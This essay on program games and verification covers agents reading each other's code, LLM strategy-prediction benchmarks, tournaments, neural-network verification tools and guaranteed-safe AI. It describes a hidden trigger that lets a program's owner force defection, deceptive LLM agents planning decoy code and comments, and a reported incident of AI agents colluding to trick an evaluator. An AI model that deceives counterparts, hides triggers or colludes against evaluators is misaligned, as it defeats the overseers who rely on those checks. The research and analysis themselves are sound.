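TangledBot runs almost instantly because it only has to evaluate F once. The reader has the harder job of determining whether any message could make F true. If F has no solution, TangledBot always cooperates. If the author first picked a secret v and then built F so that v makes it true, the owner can trigger a defection at any time. With some care, the author can make the two versions impossible to tell apart with any tool the reader has the resources to run.

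The example supports the claim that an adversary can produce hard cases whenever it wants, so a reader can't dismiss them as rare, at one program in 10^905. The difficulty doesn't come from undecidability, though, because the reader could in principle try all 2^600 messages.

TangledBot gains little, however, against a sound reader that defects on "unknown". The reader gets at least 0, and TangledBot's owner gets 0 if the bot defects and −1 if it cooperates. A hostile author can force the answer "unknown" but gains nothing from it unless the reader cooperates with opponents it can't read. Malware authors do gain, because antivirus software usually allows files it can't read. Blocking all such files would also block plenty of legitimate software, since honest companies compress and encrypt their programs to save space or prevent copying.

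### The incentive to be legible

If readers do defect on "unknown", cooperators that are hard to read lose out. Suppose an opponent would do whatever the reader does, but its code is too messy for the reader to analyze. The reader returns "unknown" and defects, so both get 0. If the opponent's programmer had written it legibly, both would have got 2. The programmer should therefore be willing to give up as much as 2 points per game for legibility. Legible code doesn't give a defector the same advantage, because a sound reader never certifies a defector.

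A participant in an early online discussion of agents reading each other's code argued informally that an agent that wants to cooperate, or to make a credible threat, will prefer code that others can easily prove things about. Critch and colleagues later made the argument formally for DUPOC. They add that DUPOC also cooperates with opponents that reward legible cooperation in others, so the pressure to be legible could spread from one agent to the next. They leave open the question of when a population containing DUPOCs would evolve into one where everybody rewards legible cooperation.

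A simple calculation suggests that a reader's incentive to insist on readable code depends on how many cooperators are already readable. Suppose 80% of opponents do whatever the reader does and 20% always defect. If half of the willing cooperators are readable, the unreadable opponents are the other half (40% of the population) and the defectors (20%). Two-thirds of the unreadable opponents would then cooperate, so a reader that cooperates with them earns 1 point on average and one that refuses earns 0. Refusing is better only when fewer than a third of the unreadable opponents are willing to cooperate, which here requires more than 87.5% of willing cooperators to be readable already. Until then, each reader has a reason to cooperate with unreadable opponents, which removes the reason to be readable. For readable code to spread, some readers must insist on it at a loss or be powerful enough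 to lose little by refusing.

The argument also requires cooperation to be conditional. If a program legibly cooperates with everyone, as CooperateBot does, PrudentBot can detect that it is safe to exploit and defects, so the program gets −1. An unreadable program that led both sides to defect would have scored higher.

### Where the incentive fails

The argument fails if the reader would lose too much by refusing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, refusing leaves the reader with 0. Suppose instead that the opponent is the only supplier of something the reader needs, and that refusing leaves the reader with −0.7. The reader then does better to cooperate on "unknown" whenever 3p − 1 is greater than −0.7, where p is the share of unreadable opponents that are willing to cooperate. This requires only that p exceed 10%. The supplier then gets its 2 points without showing its code. Companies that sell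 access to AI models without releasing the weights have many customers, who evidently prefer using an unreadable model to having no model.

An owner may also value secrecy more than the deal. The code of an agent that negotiates prices may reveal the highest price it would pay, and a trading firm's code may be its main asset. If an owner would lose more than 2 points by disclosing the code, the owner will accept mutual defection. Cryptographic proofs weaken this objection because in principle they let an owner prove one property of a program while hiding the rest, but someone still has to find a proof of that property.

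Making an agent legible may take too much work, as the years spent on seL4's proof suggest. But the work is done only once, so it may still be worthwhile if the agent plays enough games. If only a tenth of its opponents insist on readable code, legibility is worth 0.2 points per game, or 200 points over 1,000 games. A loss of ability is worse, because it affects every game. An author who replaces a neural network with a few readable rules may end up with an agent too weak to be worth dealing with. Sometimes the author can avoid this by putting the decision to cooperate in a short, readable routine and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. The routine then has to control the agent's action, and everyone can see any bug in it.

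The author also needs to know what code the reader can analyze. Developers of eBPF programs rewrite safe code to suit one particular verifier. If every reader used a different tool, an author might have to rewrite the same program for each one, and the versions might conflict.

A reader fails most seriously when defectors can fool it into answering "cooperates". Critch and colleagues' proof that nobody can exploit DUPOC assumes that its proof checker is sound, but many of the readers people write are far from sound. In a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for open-source programs described in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), many entrants searched the opponent's code for a certain string that meant "I will cooperate with you", cooperated if they found it, and defected otherwise. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, admits that this doesn't quite make sense on close inspection,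 but suggests that such tricks can be better than nothing when there is little computing time. They may well be when the opponents are friendly, but a defector can get 3 points just by putting the string in a comment.

Better tools have the same weakness to a smaller degree. UAutomizer's very low rate of wrong certificates in SV-COMP is informative only about programs that weren't written to cause errors. Suppose 10% of opponents are legible cooperators and the rest are defectors. If the tool wrongly certifies a share f of the defectors, a reader that trusts it earns 0.2 − 0.9f on average, which is positive as long as f is below 22%. But a defector who finds a program that the tool wrongly certifies can publish it, and the others can copy it. Then f rises to 1 and the reader earns −0.7. The cooperators who went to the trouble of being legible lose too, because readers will stop trusting the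 tool.

Sharing a single verifier increases the risk of manipulation. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* describes a group whose members all rely on one trusted process, which acts only after verifying that its action will make everyone cooperate. This is logically simpler than having each member check all the others, but the group can be manipulated if the verification is unreliable.

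### Settings that meet the conditions

The incentive to write programs that pass analysis works best when one powerful party publishes its checking tool and can reject programs that fail. Microsoft could require Windows 7 drivers to pass its checks because hardware makers needed Windows more than Microsoft needed any one of them. Linux can refuse eBPF programs for the same reason. In both cases, the programmers mostly wanted to pass, and the property being checked was narrow. Linux fared much worse with hostile programmers.

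Agents that make many similar deals under a common standard could also meet the conditions. A group of companies might agree on a small language for commitments and a checker for it, and tell their agents to deal only with programs that pass. Each agent would need to be legible only about the commitment. Contracts already reduce the need to analyze other agents, because they fix the consequences of an action. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares several ways of helping agents based on language models to cooperate in four social dilemmas. Without help, the agents scored 0.072 on average, close to the score if all of them defected. Repeated play raised this to 0.587, a mediator to 0.695 and contracts to 0.801. One explanation the foundation offers is that agents can easily understand what a contract changes. Making the rules legible in this way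 may be easier than making the other agent legible.

The conditions are much harder to meet on the open internet. A browser that refused every page whose code it couldn't analyse would be useless to its owner, so browsers run the code and restrict what it can do. Rival states or firms may value secrecy more than any single deal. An attacker who wants to break in rather than cooperate loses nothing when cooperators become easier to read. Readable cooperators do help the defender in one way, because refusing unreadable programs then turns away fewer honest ones.

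## What language models do when they read each other's strategy code

An author who wants to write a legible program has to know which analyser the reader will use. This matters less if the reader is a language model, which will assess code in almost any style. But the assessment comes without a proof, so anyone relying on it needs to know how often such assessments are wrong. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, then had models write programs to play against each other.

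### Predicting ten rounds of play

The SPARC test uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library, with an average of 76 lines of code each. A model reads a strategy's code and has to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers found the right answers by running the strategies.

They tested the original code, a version without comments or informative class names, and a version in which a tool had scrambled the name of every class, function and variable. Some models answered with only "yes" or "no", and then answered again after reasoning step by step. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini reason before they answer anyway, so they have one score for each version. These are the results for six of the twelve models:

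| Model | Original, direct | Original, step by step | Scrambled, direct | Scrambled, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 41.5% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 59.8% | 83.8% | 51.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | – | 83.4% | – |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | – | 84.2% | – |

The best model, o4-mini, was wrong about roughly 30 of the original programs and 38 of the scrambled ones. Step-by-step reasoning helped every model that the researchers tested with and without it. It most helped Mistral Small, whose direct answers were worse than coin flips.

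The models were significantly less accurate on the 85 strategies that use randomness. Chance may explain some of the gap. A strategy that cooperates with probability 95% in each round has about a 60% chance of cooperating in all ten. If the "right" answer comes from a single run, even someone who understands the code perfectly will be wrong about such a strategy roughly 40% of the time.

The other 154 strategies are deterministic, so running one for ten rounds gives the answer. The models had to answer from the text alone, and their errors on these programs are the kind a programmer makes when tracing code by hand. Undecidability doesn't cause these errors, and an agent that could run the code would avoid them. SPARC also leaves out the circularity that makes program games difficult, because the opponent in the test always cooperates and never tries to predict the strategy that the model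 is reading.

Scrambling the names lowered o4-mini's score by only 3.4 percentage points, whereas renaming a single variable stops CliqueBot from recognising a copy of itself. But scrambling names is weak obfuscation, because it leaves every branch, loop and constant in place. Malware writers go much further, and a program like TangledBot, which hides its decision behind a hard formula, would be a harder test. The models may also have seen this public library in training and recognised some strategies by their structure.

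Suppose a reader is right about 87.6% of willing cooperators and 87.6% of defectors, and cooperates whenever it predicts cooperation. If 40% of opponents are willing to cooperate, it earns about 0.63 on average, compared with 0.38 for a reader with UAutomizer's success rate and 0.20 for cooperating with everyone. The comparison with UAutomizer is rough because the two tests used different programs and questions, but a reader that guesses well can clearly beat one that insists on proof. It would lose this advantage if all defectors learned to pass as cooperators, because its average would fall to 0.10. SPARC doesn't test this case, since nobody wrote its strategies to mislead a language model.

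### Programs that models write against each other

In the second experiment, each player was a copy of the language model Kimi K2. Each copy submitted a Python program that took the opponent's code as input and played ten rounds of the game. Each model then saw the results and the opponent's program, and wrote a new program. This went on for ten rounds of writing, and the researchers repeated the process ten times.

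One of the games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players, one red and one blue, move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players therefore cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the models three sets of instructions. *Self-interested* agents had to maximise their score. *Cooperative* agents had to maximise it as cooperatively as they could, without deceiving or harming the opponent, but could defend themselves. *Deceptive* agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped, including through how their code looked.

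The researchers traced how each program used the opponent's code. In both games, programs used it most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and doesn't need to read the opponent's code.

The models themselves kept reading their opponents' code, so the analysis moved from the submitted programs to the models that wrote them. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, classified only 9.9% of strategies from the second round of writing on as developed independently of the opponent's previous program. Models can do this analysis only if the game is repeated. In a one-shot program game, the model can't revise its program after seeing the opponent's, so the program itself has to do all the analysis of an unfamiliar opponent.

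Only the deceptive agents frequently used feints, meaning programs designed mainly to mislead. GPT-4o, which counted the feints, had access to each agent's private plan in English, which the opponent never saw. Its counts are therefore evidence of how often agents tried to deceive, but not of whether an opponent would have noticed.

In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move while appearing to follow a simple greedy rule. It planned to include a decoy function and a comment describing the code as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program it submitted has neither, and the loop that predicts the opponent's move is in plain view. That loop also appears to mix up the two coin colours, although the plan described the opponent's rule correctly.

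Deceptive agents didn't score much more than their opponents, and cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. The researchers then used the average scores to calculate what would happen if successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, self-interested agents took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix.

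Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but that label is stronger than the evidence supports, because the only alternatives were two other sets of instructions for the same model.

They also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Pairs of separately written programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Two separately written CliqueBots would probably have defected throughout. But the instructions suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit-for-tat, and two programs that do this will keep cooperating whether or not they read each other's code.

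### Newer models reading strategies in English

Much stronger models have appeared since these experiments. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) used three of them on a related task in which the strategies are short English documents. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally with the recipient or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

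Glass tested nine strategies in all 81 pairings, including each strategy against itself. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of the decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with Opus 4.6 on 78. The disagreements were about borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counted as subsidising defectors. Fable 5's safety filter blocked eight decisions involving one harmless strategy, so an older model made them instead.

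This agreement is impressive, but it doesn't measure how well the models predict an opponent, because the model's answer is the dictator's action and there is no independent behaviour for it to get wrong. The result is better evidence that a language model could act as a consistent referee between players who submit honest documents. The tournament's rules banned secret handshakes, and Glass acknowledges that models sometimes misread cooperative strategies.

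Mirror, the highest-scoring strategy, shares if and only if the recipient would share with it. When two Mirrors meet, they satisfy this rule whether both share or both keep, as with the conditional strategies of van der Hoek and colleagues. The models chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the models rather than to the strategy. FairBot's cooperation with itself follows from Löb's theorem, but no theorem guarantees that another language model would make the same choice for Mirror.

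### Tournaments between programs that people wrote

People have had less success than one might expect writing programs that read each other. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample entry that ran its opponent against one particular CooperateBot and cooperated if the opponent cooperated with that bot. A program that cooperated only with CooperateBots could have exploited this entry.

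According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, there were 21 entries, and the top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The ranking depended a lot on luck. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner came third, and first place went to a program that cooperated only with those three. Against every other program, it waited nine seconds and then defected, so that opponents that ran it more than once might run out of time.

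One entry searched its opponent's code for words such as "quine" and "eval", and came last both times. A commenter raised Rice's theorem as an obstacle to such contests, but the entrants themselves blamed practical problems. Some didn't know the programming language or hadn't set aside enough time, and one had written a program that crashed when it ran certain opponents.

The prediction-market site Manifold later held a tournament for repeated games, with a limit of 240 characters per program and one second per move. *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* gives the scores of the 42 valid programs, including these:

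| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| Winner: runs the opponent to see how it responds to defection | 85 |
| Second: stored responses to particular opponents | 80 |
| Third: stored responses to particular opponents | 77 |
| Tit-for-tat | 66 |
| DefectBot | 57 |
| Cooperates if the opponent's code contains "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate | 55 |
| Cooperates if the opponent's code is longer than 15 characters | 50 |
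| CooperateBot | 42 |

The winner tested what its opponent would do now and after two defections in a row. If the opponent would cooperate now and defect after each defection, the winner played tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it defected. Some opponents tried to detect when another program was running them, so the winner imitated the tournament's own code closely enough to avoid detection.

When Daniel Filan defended simple text checks on AXRP, he was referring to this tournament, in which his own entry came third. He seems to have overrated the crudest checks, since the two in the table scored less than DefectBot, which doesn't read its opponent's code at all. A more elaborate program that analysed its opponent's code without running it came fifth on average over 100 reruns.

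The second- and third-placed programs could store responses because many entries were public before the deadline. Their authors presumably studied those entries beforehand, much as Kimi K2 read its opponent's last program before writing a new one. For a second tournament, the organiser supplied a function for running opponents' programs, but an entrant reported on Manifold that it regularly timed out even on simple programs with 200 milliseconds to run.

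### From strategy code to neural networks

SPARC's accuracies don't show how well one language model could predict another from its weights. The programs in SPARC and the tournaments are short texts with branches and variables that a reader can follow, whereas a neural network's weights are a long list of numbers with no such visible structure.

They are more relevant if an agent lets a short program make its decision. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, the submitted program made every move, so an opponent that understood the program didn't need to understand Kimi K2. This held for one match at a time, since Kimi K2 could submit a completely different program for the next. The opponent also had a guarantee that the program it read was the one making the moves. An agent outside the experiment would have to get that guarantee some other way.

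In Glass's game, a referee applies each agent's strategy document. Elsewhere, an agent built from a language model and a page of English instructions uses its own network to interpret those instructions, and it could misread or ignore them. Another agent might therefore predict the wrong action even if it understood every word.

Agents based on neural networks can also cooperate without analysing each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Their summary doesn't mention any agent reading another's program, and a test of code reading would have given little warning of the incident.

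## What it costs to prove something about a neural network

A trained neural network is an exact mathematical function, so researchers can prove things about it even though its weights are hard to read. They have built tools that do this automatically.

### Why nobody can check every input

As Melo and colleagues pointed out, a computer could in principle settle any question about a fixed network by trying every input up to some maximum length. But a language model that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each from a list of 100,000, has 10^5000 possible inputs. A computer trying a billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^26.

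If the reader knows exactly what text the opponent will receive, it can run the opponent's network on that text. It needs a proof when the text isn't settled, as when TangledBot's owner can still send a message. A proof can cover an enormous set of inputs without trying each one.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum and output it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This opponent has two of them, and its input x can be any number from −1 to 1:

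```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, -x)
y = a + b
return C if y < 1.5, else D
```

Interval analysis finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. That range includes values above 1.5, so the analysis can't rule out defection. The bound is too loose because it allows a and b to both be 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

The analyser can fix this by splitting on the state of the first neuron. If x is at least 0, then a = x and b = 0. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the opponent always cooperates.

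Here the first split also settled the state of the second neuron. In a larger network, many neurons may be undetermined, meaning their sums are positive for some inputs and negative for others. Splitting on n of them can produce 2^n cases. In each case the network is a linear formula, which standard methods handle quickly, so the search always ends with the right answer. With 300 undetermined neurons, however, there could be about 2 × 10^90 cases.

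Better bounds reduce the need to split. When x is between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and shows that y is at most 1, without splitting. Today's leading tools use linear bounds like these and split only when the bounds are too loose. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), an older tool called Reluplex delays splitting by letting a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input. It repairs the inconsistencies as it goes and splits only on neurons where repair isn't enough.

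### How hard the problem is in the worst case

Verifying a ReLU network means deciding whether some input that meets given linear conditions leads to an output that meets others. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that this problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that the argument needs more care. The usual way to show that a problem is in NP is to have a computer guess a solution and check it quickly, but this works for real numbers only if there is a limit on how long they take to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), their expanded version of the paper, supplies that limit and extends the result to every activation function made of straight pieces.

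Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer, since a small network can represent a logical formula. Consider the clause "x1 or x2 or not x3", where 1 means true and 0 means false. It is false only when x1 and x2 are 0 and x3 is 1. The neuron max(0, x3 − x1 − x2) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per clause, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. Two more neurons per variable can detect inputs other than 0 and 1. TangledBot's author could therefore hide formula F in a network with one hidden layer.

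Language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare different positions in a text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a text and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. They asked whether an algorithm can determine if such a transformer accepts at least one text.

No algorithm can do this for every transformer if texts can have any length and the arithmetic has unlimited precision. The proof uses an undecidable puzzle about covering a region of unlimited size with tiles whose neighbours must match. A text can list the tiles of a proposed solution, and attention lets the transformer compare neighbouring tiles. The problem remains undecidable even if precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so that doubling the length adds a fixed number of bits.

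Limiting either the length or the precision makes the problem decidable but still hard. With fixed precision it is NEXPTIME-hard, which is worse than NP-complete because NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

These transformers read an input but don't generate output step by step. Sälzer and colleagues cite earlier proofs that transformers which do both are *Turing-complete*, meaning they can carry out any computation given enough steps. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved the same for recurrent networks, which feed their own state back into themselves. Their construction stores an entire memory in the digits of a few neurons' values, so it needs unlimited precision.

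| System | Assumptions | Is there an input that leads to a given output? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | fixed size | decidable, NP-complete |
| Transformer that only reads | any length, precision unlimited or growing with the length | undecidable |
| Transformer that only reads | at most n tokens | decidable, NP-complete (NEXPTIME-complete if measured against the number of digits in n) |
| Transformer that only reads | any length, fixed precision | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
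| Recurrent network, or transformer that generates text | unlimited steps and precision | undecidable |

No deployed model meets the assumptions that lead to undecidability. Models typically store numbers in 16 bits or fewer and read a limited number of tokens, and providers cap output length. An agent that saves notes to files can get around the limit on how much it reads, but its storage is finite too, so the obstacle is again the amount of computation required.

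### What verifiers can do now

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, tests these tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools. Each task gives the tool a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool must prove that the condition always holds or find an input that violates it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so, as in SV-COMP, a tool should answer only if the answer is at least about 94% likely to be correct.

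The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, while the best tool for C programs in SV-COMP solved 59%. It found 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and the organisers penalised one answer. But this rate depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The participants voted on which sets of tasks to include in the main track, and α,β-CROWN's own team had proposed seven of the 24. Nearly a third of all tasks concern text classifiers with only 4,000 parameters each. These are α,β-CROWN's results on five of the sets:

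| Networks | Parameters | Time per task | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

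The tools have improved a lot on the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each. In 2017, some verification tasks on them took days or never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 tasks, and α,β-CROWN solves most of them in a few seconds or less. Good bounds eliminate nearly all of the 2 × 10^90 cases that 300 neurons could produce.

The tools did worse on the vision transformers than on VGG16, a network about 1,800 times as large. The difficulty of verification depends on the architecture and on how much the input can vary, as well as on size. In some VGG16 tasks only a single pixel can change, so most neurons' states are already settled. Attention multiplies numbers that each depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to find. The comparison also somewhat overstates how hard the transformers are to verify, because α,β-CROWN's team removed the images that a simple method could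 already verify.

Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties. This may be a real advance, but nobody knows the right answers for these properties, and the organisers penalised ACT for 10 answers on other tasks. The competition doesn't yet require tools to supply proofs that others can check, though Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

The transformers in this test are far simpler than a language model. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of the original images correctly. Most companies don't publish the sizes of their best models, but Llama 4 Maverick, the model that FlashProve's developers used, has 400 billion parameters, more than five million times as many as these transformers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) adapts methods for splitting large models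 across many GPUs. This helps with memory but doesn't reduce the number of cases a verifier may have to consider.

The properties are also narrow. Each transformer task covers one image, in which each colour value can change by at most 1/255. A similar proof about an opponent would show that it cooperates on inputs almost identical to one example, but would not cover a message with different words.

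Proofs can cover much more when the network is small. One set of tasks combines a network that controls a machine with a model of how the machine moves. The tool has to prove that if the machine is in a safe state now, it will still be in one after the next step. Such a proof covers a run of any length, so an agent that acts in an endless loop can sometimes be analyzed. Three tools settled all 12 of these tasks, but the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters and each state consists of only two to six numbers.

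Most of the tools also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that an answer very close to the boundary can therefore change with the software that runs the network. Knowing this, an opponent's author could look for an input where rounding changes the decision.

### Networks written for or against the verifier

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it performs worse at its main task. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5% of test images correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of these images right. For 66% of all the images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no small change to the image would alter the correct answer. When the permitted change was four times as large, a similar network classified 57% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could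 complete the proof for 35%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 tasks for the six networks, and on 14% for one of them.

In principle, a network's author might not have to give up so much. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses theorems showing that there is a network that closely imitates the original and can be verified with simple interval analysis. But building the imitation is likely to take exponentially many neurons, so few authors could use this to make their agents easier to verify.

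A network's designer can also make it harder to verify without changing what it does. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites networks so that neurons with settled states become undetermined, much as malware writers add confusing branches to a program. The two best verifiers still solved all 120 tasks built with Relusplitter, but the third-placed one solved only 78%. However, Relusplitter uses no secret knowledge, and a network with a hard formula hidden in it could be much harder to verify.

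Verifiers have become easier to build. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second, with 3,108 tasks settled and no penalties. Agents could improve their own tools in the same way, but so could anyone building hostile networks.

### Bounding the probability of one reply

A reader in a program game only needs to know what its opponent will do when given one input, the reader's own code. If the opponent is a language model, the answer is a probability, because the model usually picks each token at random from a distribution that its network computes.

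*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that explores the possible replies to one prompt and calculates bounds on the probability that the reply has some property. Suppose the network gives a 70% probability to the reply "cooperate", 10% to "defect" and 20% to partial replies that the verifier hasn't finished exploring. The probability of cooperation is then between 70% and 90%. Exploring further narrows this range, and the bounds are correct whenever the search stops. With the same amount of computation, the verifier certifies up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on random sampling.

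This works best when most of the probability falls on a few replies, but agents often reason at length before answering. If a model's most likely token always has a 90% probability, the chance that it picks the most likely token 1,000 times in a row is about 10^−46. Almost all the probability is then spread over texts that the verifier will never reach, even if nearly all of them end with "cooperate". The verifier also needs access to the network's probabilities, and the owner of a closed model can refuse it.

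### No formal definition of "cooperates"

All these tools need a precise statement of the property to prove. The program game supplies one, but for an agent that negotiates by email, nobody has a formula that separates cooperative messages from uncooperative ones. For example, "We will deliver on Friday" may be a sincere commitment or a way to stall a customer who is about to choose another supplier.

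In the safeNLP tasks, researchers try to represent the meaning of a sentence mathematically. One of the two networks recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers wrote variants of each sentence with the same meaning and took the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains them all. The verifier must prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

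A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers the variants the researchers thought of, but a user might phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also leaves out the much larger language model that produces the numbers.

A reader could instead let another network judge whether a reply is cooperative and prove that the opponent's replies always satisfy this judge. That property is precise, but the proof would inherit every mistake the judge makes. If the opponent's author could test replies on the judge, they would look for deceptive ones that it accepts. *BEAVER* requires its user to supply the procedure that decides whether a reply has the property.

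Until a new version in 2026, the competition's standard format for stating these properties also couldn't express a property of two networks together, such as "if the first cooperates, so does the second". The new version helps only if someone has already defined cooperation, for example as sending a payment of at least £100 to a given account. Agents that act through structured commands like this are much easier to specify than agents that make promises in English.

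### Guaranteed-safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to base the safety of powerful AI on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A safety specification states what outcomes are acceptable, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and a verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The verifier doesn't have to produce a full proof. It could calculate a bound on the probability of harm, using a method that approaches the true value at a known rate. Checks on the system while it runs also count.

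In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough and the verification is sound. He would rather work out which threats are worrying and deal with them directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades. He is extremely sceptical that it will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls these the two most substantive critiques its author knows of.

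Steve Omohundro, who co-authored the framework, replied in a comment on Dickson's post. He agrees that understanding why engineers haven't adopted formal methods more widely is useful, and that the transition to provably safe systems could be very hard. But he expects proof to become more necessary as AI creates much more powerful adversaries, and more feasible as AI gets much better at mathematics. He also argues that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified.

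VNN-COMP's results support Dickson on existing language models, since the competing tools have trouble verifying transformers millions of times smaller. Omohundro's prediction about mathematics looks more plausible now that Claude has written most of the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues, as well as a verifier that nearly won VNN-COMP. Better mathematics may produce shorter proofs, particularly if people learn what the networks compute, but it can't supply the missing definition of cooperation.

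Hatfield-Dodds's objection matters little in a program game, where the payoff table is the whole world model. It matters far more when an agent promises to deliver goods, because a proof about the agent's messages doesn't show that the goods will arrive. Omohundro's advice to design for verification has worked for Airbus, seL4 and Cedar, but an agent trying to verify its opponent can't follow it, because somebody else designed the opponent.

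## Whether interpretability can make neural agents readable

The tools in VNN-COMP prove properties of a network without showing how it works. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to recover, from the trained weights, an algorithm that people can follow. If this worked on an opponent's network, an agent could analyse the algorithm instead of the network, as it would a legible program.

### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

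In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, with about 8,000 weights each, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers give the right answer for 99.92% of the possible four-number sequences.

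The simplest proof is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the sequence would multiply that total by more than 64.

The researchers then studied the weights and found a simple mechanism. The network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, so the largest number in the sequence gets the most attention. It then copies what it attends to.

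Even part of this knowledge makes the proof much shorter. For example, the researchers prove that a transformer of this kind gets the sequence 5, 60, 20, 31 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, such as 5, 60, 5, 31 and 20, 60, 20, 31. These keep the largest number and the last one, and use at most one other number. There are far fewer simple sequences, because their number grows with the cube of the vocabulary's size instead of its fourth power, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. A still shorter proof uses the whole mechanism, but considers numbers only in pairs and assumes the worst case for everything else.

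| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Simple sequences only ("cubic") | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Whole mechanism ("sub-cubic") | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Whole mechanism, with parts bounded separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

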